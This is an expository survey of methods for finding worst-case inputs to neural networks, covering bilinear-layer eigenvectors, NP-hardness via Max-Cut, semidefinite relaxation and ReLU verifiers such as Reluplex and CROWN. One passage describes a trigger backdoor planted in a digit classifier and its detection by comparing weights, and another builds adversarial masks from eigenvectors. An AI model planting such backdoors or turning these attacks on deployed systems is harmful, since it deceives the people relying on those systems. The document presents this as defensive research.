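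Many of the top eigenvectors are recognisable. For the digit 5, the first two with positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues respond to evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues are large. In the earlier paper, keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The top eigenvectors are also fairly stable between training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means identical directions).

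The eigenvectors maximise a score over a ball of embeddings, which generally corresponds to a stretched region of pixel space, so these images are not exactly the worst-case images. This is easy to correct because the first layer is linear. If E holds the embedding weights, the worst-case image in a ball around zero is the top eigenvector of EᵀQE. Real pixels also have a limited range, which turns the input set into a box and makes the problem much harder.

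Training with noise makes the eigenvectors easier to interpret. In networks trained without it, Pearce and colleagues found eigenvectors with large values at scattered pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have ink. This is a sign of overfitting, in which a network learns chance patterns in its training data. Adding random noise to the inputs removed most of these spots and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. In earlier experiments, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg added noise before every layer, and accuracy on new images rose from 98.05% to 98.34%.

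The evidence on whether noise also shortens the analysis is inconsistent. The main text of the later paper by Pearce and colleagues links more noise to fewer important eigenvalues, but measurements in an appendix show noise increasing the number of important eigenvectors. A penalty on large weights reduced that number.

### A hidden image and a set of attacks

In a stronger test, Pearce and colleagues checked whether the eigenvectors could recover something the experimenters already knew. They used a public challenge in which a classifier answers "True" if an image resembles a secret target or its photographic negative, and "False" otherwise. The target was a particular handwritten 1. Earlier solvers had worked out the rule for the original network, but they needed the dataset and a hint about what to look for.

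Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and then, without using any images, analysed the margin, "True" minus "False". It had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target. The target's negative also counts as a match because a quadratic score is the same for a pattern and its negative. However, the result applies only to their own network, because the method doesn't work on the original architecture.

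This network needed biases to learn a threshold for "similar enough", so the eigenvector comes from the matrix extended with a coordinate for the bias. This eigenvector accurately describes what the network computes, but finding the input with the highest margin in a given ball would still require solving a trust-region problem.

Pearce and colleagues also used the digit eigenvectors to build adversarial masks, which are fixed patterns that push many different images towards a chosen wrong digit. Adding an eigenvector to the images works poorly because eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so a pattern that activates one may activate several. They therefore calculated the pseudoinverse of a matrix of top eigenvectors, which generalises the inverse to matrices that aren't square. Each row of the pseudoinverse is a mask whose dot product is 1 with one eigenvector and 0 with the others.

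Building the masks took no training and no runs of the network. A mask for the digit 3 doesn't look like a 3, but it reduced accuracy much more than the same mask with its pixels shuffled, and the network misclassified many of the images as 3s. This worked even on a network trained with noise. For a network trained without noise, Pearce and colleagues exploited the overfitting directly by making masks that changed only the outer pixels, which are active in fewer than 1% of images.

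The masks show that the eigenvectors affect the network's decisions, but they are not proven worst cases. A pseudoinverse row is the smallest pattern that satisfies a set of overlap conditions, and those conditions leave out the remaining eigenvectors, which also affect the scores. The mask is also the same for every image. Solving the trust-region problem for a particular image's margin would give the worst change to that image, which could be considerably more damaging than the mask.

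The weights can also reveal behaviour that ordinary test images miss. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer bilinear network to read house numbers, then taught it to answer 9 whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The trigger worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean test images was 81%. The network's outputs on clean images barely changed after this training. When the researchers compared the functions defined by the weights, they did find a change and traced it to the output for 9. Their comparison averages over random inputs rather than finding a maximum, and it requires an earlier, clean version of the network.

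### One layer inside a language model

In a language model, a bilinear layer sits between other layers, and its individual outputs rarely have an obvious meaning. Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find more meaningful output directions. They studied a 6-layer model trained on simple children's stories and two larger models, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, trained on web text.

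One feature they examined is active after negation words such as "not" and helps to reverse the sentiment of the next word. It needs both a sentiment s and a negation n as input, so it behaves roughly like their product. The product sn equals ((s + n)² − (s − n)²)/4, which has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. If either input is missing, the two squares cancel. The real feature had two eigenvalues that stood out, 0.62 and −0.66, which is close to this pattern. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked the example.

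They then tested how well a few eigenvectors could predict the activation of many such features. On inputs where a feature was active, the average correlation between predicted and actual activation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. The results depend heavily on the autoencoder. Training one for 16 times as long raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error changed by only about 10%.

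The eigenvalues limit the error on each particular input, which a high correlation doesn't do. If we discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is between −0.1 and 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.1 for any input of length 1 or less, including inputs that the earlier layers may never produce. Pearce and colleagues suggest that bounds on the parts left out of an explanation could lead to better safety guarantees.

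This kind of analysis is still rare. In *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) found only a few recent works on language models that study this algebraic structure directly.

### The cost of quadratic layers

Exact answers of this kind are useful only if developers are willing to train networks with bilinear layers. Many current language models use a similar layer called SwiGLU, which also multiplies two linear functions but first passes one of them through a smooth nonlinear function, so the output is not quadratic.

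Replacing SwiGLU with a bilinear layer seems to make small models only slightly worse. Sharkey cites tests by Noam Shazeer on models of about 120 million parameters, in which bilinear layers did at least as well as ReLU layers and only slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues compared models of about 30 million parameters. When trained on the same amount of data, the bilinear model had a loss (prediction error) of 1.337, against 1.321 for SwiGLU. When trained for the same time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336.

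An existing model can also be converted. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually made the activation function in its SwiGLU layers linear while continuing to train it. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the change, and the gap was still shrinking.

A transformer, the standard design for language models, also has attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. Ordinary attention uses exponentials, so making the whole model polynomial requires replacing attention too. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe a bilinear attention layer whose output is a polynomial of degree 5. The eigenvector result therefore applies to the quadratic layers inside such a model but not to the model as a whole.

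An experiment in January 2026 tested both replacements in models of about 500 million parameters trained on web text. Switching from SwiGLU to bilinear layers made almost no difference. With bilinear attention as well, the model needed about 4% more batches of data to reach the same loss.

The 4% figure is uncertain. The models with bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters, and the comparison assumed equal speed per step, although ordinary attention ran much faster because its code was highly optimised. In earlier runs with smaller models, the polynomial versions did much worse, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for ordinary attention. Given all this, the experimenter estimated that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than the standard kind. The experimenter did not measure how the gap changes with scale, so its size for a much larger model is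 unknown.

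## Box-shaped input sets and stacked quadratic layers

The eigenvector method works only for a single quadratic layer whose inputs form a ball. But pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so the allowed images form a box, and most networks have several layers. Either change makes the exact maximum NP-hard to find. A fast method for any NP-hard problem could also be used to solve many other problems quickly, and most researchers believe no such method exists.

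### From a ball to a box

Let f(x) = −(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃), and let each coordinate vary between −1 and 1. The matrix of f has zeros on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else, and its largest eigenvalue is 0.5. Every point in the box has squared length at most 3, so f is at most 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

The true maximum is 1. With two coordinates fixed, f is linear in the third, so we can move that coordinate to one end of its range without lowering f. Doing this for each coordinate leads to a corner of the box, where every coordinate is 1 or −1. Either exactly two coordinates are then equal, so one product is 1, the other two are −1, and f = 1, or all three are equal and f = −3. Reaching 1.5 would require three coordinates that are each 1 or −1 and add up to zero, which is impossible.

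This is a small case of the Max-Cut problem. Given a graph, which is a set of points with edges joining some of the pairs, the problem is to divide the points into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Let xᵢ be 1 if point i is in the first group and −1 if it is in the second. The edge joining points i and j runs between the groups exactly when xᵢxⱼ = −1. If f is the sum of −xᵢxⱼ over all m edges, then (f + m)/2 edges run between the groups. For a triangle, the largest value of f is 1, so at most (1 + 3)/2 = 2 edges can run between the groups.

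Every graph gives a quadratic function of this kind, which a bilinear layer with one hidden unit per edge can compute. A method that always found the exact maximum of one bilinear layer over a box would therefore solve Max-Cut, which is NP-hard.

NP-hardness describes the hardest cases, and many others are easy. For example, the sum of x² + 0.1x over 784 pixels is also a quadratic over a box, but we can maximise it one pixel at a time. The difficulty comes from products of different coordinates, and we have to find out by experiment how much those products matter in a trained network.

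### Semidefinite relaxation

The standard way to get an upper bound is semidefinite relaxation. It replaces each number xᵢ with a vector vᵢ of length 1, and each product xᵢxⱼ with the dot product vᵢ · vⱼ. The numbers 1 and −1 correspond to vectors pointing in opposite directions along a single line, so the new problem includes every corner of the box and its maximum is at least as high as the original one. Unlike the original problem, it has no local maxima lower than the global maximum, and known algorithms solve it in polynomial time.

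For the triangle, the best choice is three vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Every dot product is then −0.5, so the relaxation gives 1.5, the same as the eigenvalue bound. Three numbers cannot achieve this because their pairwise products cannot all be negative.

In other cases the relaxation is tighter than the eigenvalue bound. Suppose each coordinate has a weight κᵢ ≥ 0 such that κ₁x₁² + κ₂x₂² + … is at least f(x) everywhere. Inside the box each xᵢ² is at most 1, so f is at most the sum of the weights. The eigenvalue bound uses the same weight for every coordinate, whereas semidefinite relaxation finds the weights with the smallest sum. For 4x₁² + x₂², equal weights of 4 give a bound of 8, while weights of 4 and 1 give 5, which is the true maximum.

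Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, used the weights to make the method practical for larger networks. Standard solvers need memory proportional to the fourth power of the number of neurons and time proportional to the sixth, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the memory by 16 and the time by 64. Their solver starts from a guess at the weights. If the guess violates the condition, the solver computes how far the smallest eigenvalue of the relevant matrix falls below zero and adds that amount to every weight, which restores a valid bound. For the triangle, guessing zero for all three weights gives a smallest eigenvalue of −0.5, so each weight is raised to 0.5 and the bound is 1.5. The solver can stop after any step with a valid bound, and its memory grows only in proportion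 to the number of neurons.

The tests used ReLU networks, because quadratic constraints can describe a ReLU exactly. The output y of a ReLU with input z satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) ≤ 0, which together make y the larger of 0 and z. On a network trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits, the method proved that 88% of test images were safe from any change of up to 0.1 per pixel. A relaxation built only from linear constraints proved this for 1%. For small colour photographs, with changes of up to 2/255, the figures were 40% and 6%.

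The same approach should work for stacked quadratic layers. If we treat each hidden unit's output as a new variable, every layer becomes a set of quadratic constraints. Dathathri and colleagues note that their formulation covers any quadratic objective with quadratic constraints, but this doesn't establish how tight the bound would be for stacked layers.

### How good the relaxation is

For Max-Cut, the relaxation has a proven guarantee. Goemans and Williamson showed how to turn its vectors back into numbers by picking a random direction and setting xᵢ to 1 if vᵢ is within 90 degrees of it and to −1 otherwise. If the vectors at the two ends of an edge are at an angle θ, this cuts the edge with probability θ/π, while the relaxation counts the edge as (1 − cos θ)/2 of a cut. The ratio of the first quantity to the second is smallest at about 134 degrees, where it is 0.8786.

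The average number of edges the random division cuts is then at least 87.86% of the relaxation's bound. The true maximum lies between this average and the bound, so the bound is at most about 14% too high. On the triangle, the bound is 2.25 edges and the average is 2.

This guarantee is less useful for a neural network's margin, because it applies to the number of edges cut and not to f. On the triangle, the bound on the cut is only 12.5% too high, but the bound on f is 50% too high. Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges and the best division cuts 550 of them, so the maximum of f is 2 × 550 − 1,000 = 100. With only this guarantee, the relaxation's bound on the cut could be as high as 626 edges, which corresponds to f = 252. If the danger level were 200, the network would be safe, but the relaxation might not prove it.

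Adding more terms can tighten the bound. At every corner of the box, the triangle function satisfies

1 − f = ¼(1 − f)²,

because 1 − f is always either 0 or 4. A square is never negative, so f never exceeds 1. This proof succeeds where the weights failed because it involves products of products, such as x₁x₂ multiplied by x₂x₃. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, use proofs of this type for networks with ReLU and other activation functions. They work from a theorem that supplies a series of tests, each at least as accurate as the one before.

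Each step up the series requires much more computation. For a 784-pixel image, the basic relaxation uses a matrix with about 800 rows, while the next level needs more than 300,000 because it has a row for every pair of pixels. Newton and Papachristodoulou reduce the computation by splitting one large constraint into several smaller ones, which is possible because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours.

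### What the Unique Games proof settled

Until October 2026, nobody knew whether a fast method could guarantee a ratio better than 0.8786 for every graph. The answer depended on Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each rule links two variables, and choosing a value for either one determines the other's value. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can.

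OpenAI published an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, together with a version for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that the conjecture implies that many optimisation problems, including Max-Cut, are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than semidefinite relaxation does. These limits were conditional on the conjecture and are now theorems.

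For several problems, OpenAI also published proofs that do not use the conjecture. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results, lists a proof that approximating Max-Cut within any fixed factor better than the Goemans–Williamson ratio is NP-hard. It also lists a proof that Min-UnCut, which asks for the division that leaves the fewest edges uncut, is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor. If u is the smallest possible number of uncut edges, the maximum of f is the total number of edges minus 2u. So estimating how far the maximum falls below the total number of edges is NP-hard in general, even to within a factor of a thousand.

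A verifier therefore can't guarantee a better ratio on every graph by moving to a fixed higher level of relaxation, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions. A solver may still find the exact maximum for a particular network, either because the network's quadratic is easy to maximize or because the solver runs long enough.

### Stacking layers

Each added quadratic layer squares and multiplies the outputs of the previous one, which doubles the degree of the polynomial. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) describes networks of L stacked bilinear layers, whose outputs are polynomials of degree up to 2ᴸ. Two layers can give degree 4, and ten can give degree 1,024. Writing out the polynomial quickly becomes impractical. With 784 inputs, a quadratic has about 309,000 coefficients and a polynomial of degree 4 has about 16 billion.

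The ball no longer makes the problem easy, because maximising even a cubic over a ball is NP-hard. The proof, which goes back to Yurii Nesterov and which Hillar and Lim also use, encodes another graph problem. A clique is a group of points in which every pair is joined by an edge, and finding the size of the largest clique is NP-hard. Give each point i a variable xᵢ and each edge a variable zᵢⱼ, and let f be the sum of xᵢxⱼzᵢⱼ over all the edges. If the largest clique has ω points, the maximum of f over the unit ball is

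(2/(3√3)) · √((1 − 1/ω)/2).

For a triangle, ω is 3 and the maximum is about 0.222. For a graph that has edges but no triangle, it is about 0.192. Computing the maximum exactly would therefore give the size of the largest clique. Two bilinear layers with biases can compute this function. The first multiplies xᵢ by xⱼ and passes zᵢⱼ through unchanged, and the second multiplies xᵢxⱼ by zᵢⱼ. In general, cubics and higher polynomials cannot be split into separate terms the way eigenvectors split a quadratic.

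Extra layers improve accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, the quadratic networks built by Dooms and colleagues reached 83.8% accuracy with one layer and 86.5% with four. ReLU networks of the same depths reached 85.7% and 88.0%, about two points higher.

A trained stack may also be simpler than its degree suggests. Dooms and colleagues decomposed a three-layer network and found that they could remove about 70% of its internal dimensions without losing accuracy. About 90% of the weight in the first two layers, by norm, was in products with the constant input, which are linear terms. They could therefore trace the last layer's top eigenvectors back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear, and the resulting images looked like digits. But these images are not proven worst cases, because the tracing ignores the remaining nonlinear terms, which an adversarial input might depend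 on.

### A verifier for polynomial networks

Abad Rocamora and colleagues built VPN, an exact verifier for polynomial networks over boxes. In the networks they tested, each step multiplies the hidden units by another linear function of the original input, so the degree rises by one per step rather than doubling.

VPN adds a term to the objective that removes its false peaks. If coordinate xᵢ ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, the term is α(xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ), summed over all the coordinates. It is never negative inside the box, so the new function is never below f. If α is large enough, the new function is concave, which means that it curves downwards in every direction and gradient ascent can find its maximum. For x² + 0.1x on the interval from −1 to 1, taking α = 1 gives

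x² + 0.1x + (1 − x²) = 1 + 0.1x.

The highest value of this line is 1.1, which is the maximum of the original function. For the triangle function, α = 0.5 gives 1.5 − 0.5(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)², so the bound is 1.5 again.

To close the gap, VPN uses branch and bound, which splits the box into smaller boxes and discards those that cannot hold the maximum. For the margin of a wrong label, it works as follows:

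1. Run gradient ascent on the true margin. If this finds an input with a positive margin, the network has failed and the search ends.
2. Run gradient ascent on the concave function to get an upper bound. If the bound is below zero, discard the box as safe.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in half along its widest side and repeat both steps on each half.
4. When no boxes remain, the network is safe against that wrong label.

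The second step is a proof only up to numerical precision, because a search that stops just short of the concave function's peak gives a value slightly below the true bound.

Splitting helps because the added term is at most αw²/4 for a coordinate of width w, so halving the width cuts that maximum to a quarter. Splitting the triangle's box at zero along all three coordinates gives eight smaller boxes. In the two where all the coordinates have the same sign, the bound drops to 0.125, and we can discard them because we already know an input that gives 1. In the other six, the bound drops only to 1.125, so we need to split them further. Splitting each of 784 coordinates once would produce about 10²³⁶ boxes, so the method depends on discarding most of them early.

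Choosing α requires an upper bound on how sharply the function can curve upwards anywhere in the box. A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature of a higher-degree polynomial varies, so VPN bounds it with interval arithmetic, which carries lower and upper bounds on each quantity through the calculation. For 96-by-96 colour images, the matrix of curvatures would have hundreds of millions of entries, so VPN works with its factors instead of storing it in full.

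Abad Rocamora and colleagues first compared VPN with Gurobi, a commercial solver that can find the exact maximum of a quadratic. They used networks of degree 2 with 16 hidden units. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 460 of 1,000 photographs correctly. When each pixel could change by up to 1/255, both methods found a bad input for 183 of these photographs and proved the other 277 safe. VPN averaged about 1 second and Gurobi 250. However, Gurobi ran until it found the exact maximum, whereas VPN stopped as soon as it had determined whether the margin could be positive.

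Gurobi was more reliable on larger boxes. For handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.05, VPN ran out of time on 12 images, while Gurobi solved all of them. Gurobi finished every problem that fitted in memory, so the NP-hardness of box-constrained quadratics did not prevent it from finding exact answers for these small networks. It ran out of memory on the 96-by-96 images, which VPN could handle.

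Results were much worse at higher degrees. The table compares the share of images that VPN proved safe with the share for which gradient search found no bad input. The true share of safe images lies between the two.

| Network tested by Abad Rocamora and colleagues | Proved safe | No bad input found |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, degree 4, changes up to 0.026 | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, degree 4, changes up to 1/255 | 45.5% | 46.7% |
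| CIFAR-10, degree 4, changes up to 2/255 | 16.5% | 30.5% |
| Digits, degree 5, 81 hidden units | 88.0% | 91.1% |
| Digits, degree 8, 24 hidden units | 0.0% | 80.2% |
| Digits, degree 8, 70 hidden units | 0.6% | 91.6% |

At degree 8, VPN could prove almost no images safe, although gradient search found no bad input for most of them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute this to errors in the interval arithmetic, which accumulate at each step and make the curvature estimate far too high. A leading verifier for ReLU networks proved 62.0% and 73.5% of images safe on networks with eight ReLU layers and similar numbers of parameters. Polynomial networks are therefore not necessarily easier to verify than ReLU networks, even though their algebra is simpler.

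The number of inputs also matters. Shrinking 96-by-96 photographs to 32 by 32 raised the share that VPN could prove safe at 1/255 from 4.8% to 17.9%, while accuracy fell from 35.1% to 31.8%. Part of the improvement came from the smaller network being harder to attack, as gradient search found no bad input for 18.0% of the small images, compared with 10.6% of the large ones. The proofs also became more complete, and the share of images with neither a proof nor a known bad input fell from 5.8% to 0.1%.

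### An exact average instead of an exact maximum

Averages of polynomials are much easier to compute than maxima. Suppose every coordinate of x is an independent random number from the standard Gaussian (bell curve) distribution. For two quadratics with matrices A and B, the average of their product is

tr(A) tr(B) + 2 tr(AB),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. For the triangle function, this formula gives an average of f² of exactly 3, with no sampling and no search. The work grows only with the square of the number of coordinates, while the maximum over a box is NP-hard.

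Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use this fact to compare two polynomial networks from their weights alone. Their measure, tensor similarity, is the average product of the two networks' outputs, divided by a factor that keeps it between −1 and 1. It equals 1 only if one network's output is always the same positive multiple of the other's. For stacked layers, they pass a small matrix from each layer to the next instead of writing out the full polynomial. To keep the computation manageable, they account only for rearrangements of the weights within each layer.

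This made it possible to compare 101 saved versions of a small language model with two bilinear attention layers. Tensor similarity showed distinct phases of training, while the older measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used the hidden black diamond, which triggers the answer 9, to test how clearly such a comparison can detect a change. They saved versions of the network from before and after it learned the trigger. They then calculated a split score, the average similarity between versions from the same side of the change minus the average similarity between versions from opposite sides. A higher score means that the change stands out more clearly.

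Comparing the networks' outputs on clean images gave a score of only 0.09, and comparing their raw weights gave 0.15. Tensor similarity gave 0.24, or 0.43 for the output for 9 alone. Comparing outputs on images that contained the diamond gave the highest score, 0.62, but an auditor would already need to know the trigger to do that.

The choice of random inputs can affect the result, because real images are not Gaussian. In a toy task with four input numbers, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared tensor similarity with the similarity of actual outputs for nine kinds of input. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of them, but fell to 0.61 when one of the four numbers was always −10, because many of the weights then had no effect on the answer.

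A tensor similarity close to 1 doesn't limit how badly a network can behave. Let f be the sum of the squares of 784 inputs, and let g be the same function plus 20x₁². The formula above gives them a similarity of 0.9994, since the extra term changes the output little on a typical random input. But the maximum over the unit ball is 1 for f and 21 for g.

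## Piecewise-linear networks and how a solver finds their maximum

The graph of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined along creases. Finding the highest point of a single piece is easy, but the number of pieces can double with each added unit. Exact solvers save work by proving that most of the pieces cannot contain the maximum.

### Flat pieces and linear programs

Let

f(x) = 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(−x),

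with x between −1 and 1, and call the two units A and B. A unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise, so A is on for x > 0.5 and B is on for x < 0. On the left f equals −x, in the middle it is 0, and on the right it is 4x − 2. The maximum is 2, at x = 1.

Gradient ascent from a negative starting point moves left and stops at x = −1, where f = 1. From x = 0.2 it does not move, because both units are off and the slope is zero. It reaches the maximum only if it starts above 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time when the starting point is chosen at random.

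An activation pattern lists which units are on and which are off, and the inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. Within a region, each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so the whole network is linear. Linear inequalities define the region. Maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities is a linear program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a network with no ReLUs needs only one such program.

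The example has four patterns. The highest value of f is 2 with only A on, 1 with only B on, and 0 with both units off. The units can't both be on, because x would have to be above 0.5 and below 0. The maximum of f is the largest of these values, 2.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to solve a linear program for each.

The count is much smaller when the input can move only along a line. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, follow the line and record each point where a unit switches on or off. In the example these points are 0 and 0.5. f is linear between switches, so its maximum must be at a switch or an end of the interval, and it is enough to check −1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The method takes polynomial time for a fixed number of layers, and often finishes in seconds on networks with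 more than 60,000 units. On a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, it found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a stretch of "weak left" that sampling had missed. However, a single line covers almost none of a box with hundreds of dimensions.

### One ReLU as four inequalities

We can also give the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, which is general-purpose software for linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let z be the input of a ReLU and y its output, and suppose we know that z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the unit with a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

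- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this gives y = z, so the unit is on. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y is 0 and the unit is off. The rest of the network is already linear, so it needs no special treatment.

The solver starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program and gives an upper bound. The output y can then rise above the true ReLU, but only as far as the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at l and u:

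y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example, A's input lies between −1.5 and 0.5, and B's lies between −1 and 1. The two lines are 0.25(x + 1) for A and 0.5(1 − x) for B. Since A has weight 4,

f(x) ≤ (x + 1) + 0.5(1 − x) = 1.5 + 0.5x,

which is at most 2. The relaxation therefore gives the exact maximum before the solver has tried any value of a.

This success depends on the values of l and u. If we had given the solver only a range of −10 to 10 for both inputs, the four inequalities would still describe the network correctly, but the upper bound would become 24 + 1.5x, or 25.5 at x = 1. The solver would then have to set the variables to 0 and 1 case by case to lower the bound.

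Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to find l and u. Applied to f itself, it gives an upper bound of 4 × 0.5 + 1 = 3, because it bounds A and B separately even though A peaks at x = 1 and B at x = −1. A linear program gives tighter ranges but takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues use interval arithmetic first, then a linear program only for units whose state is still undetermined. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the unit is stable, meaning it stays on or stays off for every allowed input, and needs no variable a.

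Computing bounds only for images near the one in question can save a lot of time. On one digit classifier, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, Tjeng and colleagues needed an average of 3.5 seconds per image, almost all of it spent finding the bounds. When they computed the bounds for all possible images instead, the average rose to 58 seconds, not counting about an hour spent computing bounds that all the images could share. The solver had to examine about 650 cases per image instead of two. Restricting the input set makes many more units stable, which helps explain why the method could handle some networks with over 100,000 ReLUs.

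### Reluplex

General-purpose solvers often did badly on neural networks before researchers found such improvements. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested Gurobi on eight simple problems about networks with 300 ReLUs. Gurobi solved three, each within about a second, and reached the four-hour time limit on each of the other five. Their own program, Reluplex, solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds.

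Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function. Suppose we ask whether f can reach 1.5 in the example. Starting from x = 0, where f = 0, Reluplex might raise A's output to 0.375, which makes f = 1.5. But A's input is still −0.5, so its output should be 0. Raising the input to 0.375 fixes the mismatch and moves x to 0.875. B is off there, as required, so f can reach 1.5 at x = 0.875, and Reluplex has found this without considering cases.

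Now suppose we ask whether f can reach 2.5. Since A contributes at most 2, B's output must be at least 0.5, which requires x ≤ −0.5. Since B contributes at most 1, A's output must be at least 0.375, which requires x ≥ 0.875. These conditions conflict, so repairing one unit breaks the other. After repairing the same unit a set number of times (five in the experiments), Reluplex splits the problem into two cases. If B is on, x is at most 0, so A is off and f is at most 1. If B is off, f is at most 2. So f cannot reach 2.5.

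The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says the key idea is to delay these splits as long as possible. Each split also narrows the ranges of other units, and Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest.

They tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, which were meant to replace a table of more than two gigabytes. For 42 of the networks, Reluplex took about eight hours in total to prove that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and the program ran out of time on the remaining four. Those 1.5 million splits are a tiny number compared with the 10⁹⁰ patterns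 that a single network could have. In another test, Reluplex took 11 hours to find an input for which a network's advice differed from the table's.

Tjeng and colleagues later used a mixed-integer program with tight bounds to find the smallest harmful changes to images 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. Gurobi's poor results in the earlier test therefore don't show that mixed-integer programming is unsuited to the problem.

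### Carrying lines through the network

Even one linear program can be slow for a large network, and a solver may need thousands. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, obtained upper bounds without solving any. Their method led to a family of algorithms named CROWN, which work as follows:

1. Find l and u for every unit, one layer at a time.
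2. Write the objective as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
3. Replace each unit that might be on or off with a straight line. Use a line above the ReLU if its weight in the sum is positive, and a line below it if the weight is negative.
4. Rewrite the result in terms of the layer before, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Maximise this linear function over the input set, using the dual norm if the set is a ball or a box.

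In the example, this gives 1.5 + 0.5x again, so the bound is 2. Interval arithmetic gives 3 because it reduces each unit to a range before combining them. The lines keep the dependence on x, so A's rise and B's fall partly cancel.

A ReLU has a single best upper line but many good lower ones, because any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below it. The original CROWN paper, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), lets each unit have its own lower line, while Weng and colleagues had always used the slope u/(u − l). A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the best slopes by gradient methods. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes it as choosing the best bound from a family of valid ones.

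For example, the function x − ReLU(x) has a maximum of 0 for x between −1 and 1. Replacing the ReLU with αx gives (1 − α)x, which is at most 1 − α. This bound is 1 when α = 0 and equals the true maximum of 0 when α = 1. Any α in between also gives a valid bound, so if a gradient search over α stops early, the bound is looser but still valid.

These calculations consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. Weng and colleagues used their bounds to estimate the smallest change to an input that could alter a network's answer. On small networks, their guaranteed minimum was within a factor of two to three of the exact value from Reluplex, and they computed it more than 10,000 times faster.

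### Closing the gap by splitting

When the upper bound is too loose, modern verifiers use branch and bound. Suppose that we have only the interval bound of 3 for the example, and that running the network at x = 1 has given us the value 2. We split on unit B:

- If B is on, x is at most 0. A's input is then at most −0.5, so A is off and f cannot exceed 1.
- If B is off, x is at least 0. A contributes at most 2 and B contributes nothing, so f cannot exceed 2.

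The maximum is therefore 2. We never had to split on A, even though A can be on or off in the second case, because the bound there already equals a value the network reaches.

In a network with many inputs, a split on a unit usually cuts the box at an angle. It may, for instance, leave only the inputs where x₁ is at least x₂. Linear programs can include this condition, but the original CROWN method cannot use it fully. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem by adding a multiple of the condition to the objective.

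For example, suppose a split restricts the line 1.5 + 0.5x to x ≤ 0. Over the full interval, the line reaches 2. For any β ≥ 0, −βx is at least 0 when x ≤ 0, so adding it to the line gives a valid upper bound there. The sum is 1.5 + (0.5 − β)x, which equals 1.5 everywhere when β = 0.5. This is the line's true maximum for x ≤ 0, found without shrinking the interval. Gradient search chooses β the same way it chooses α.

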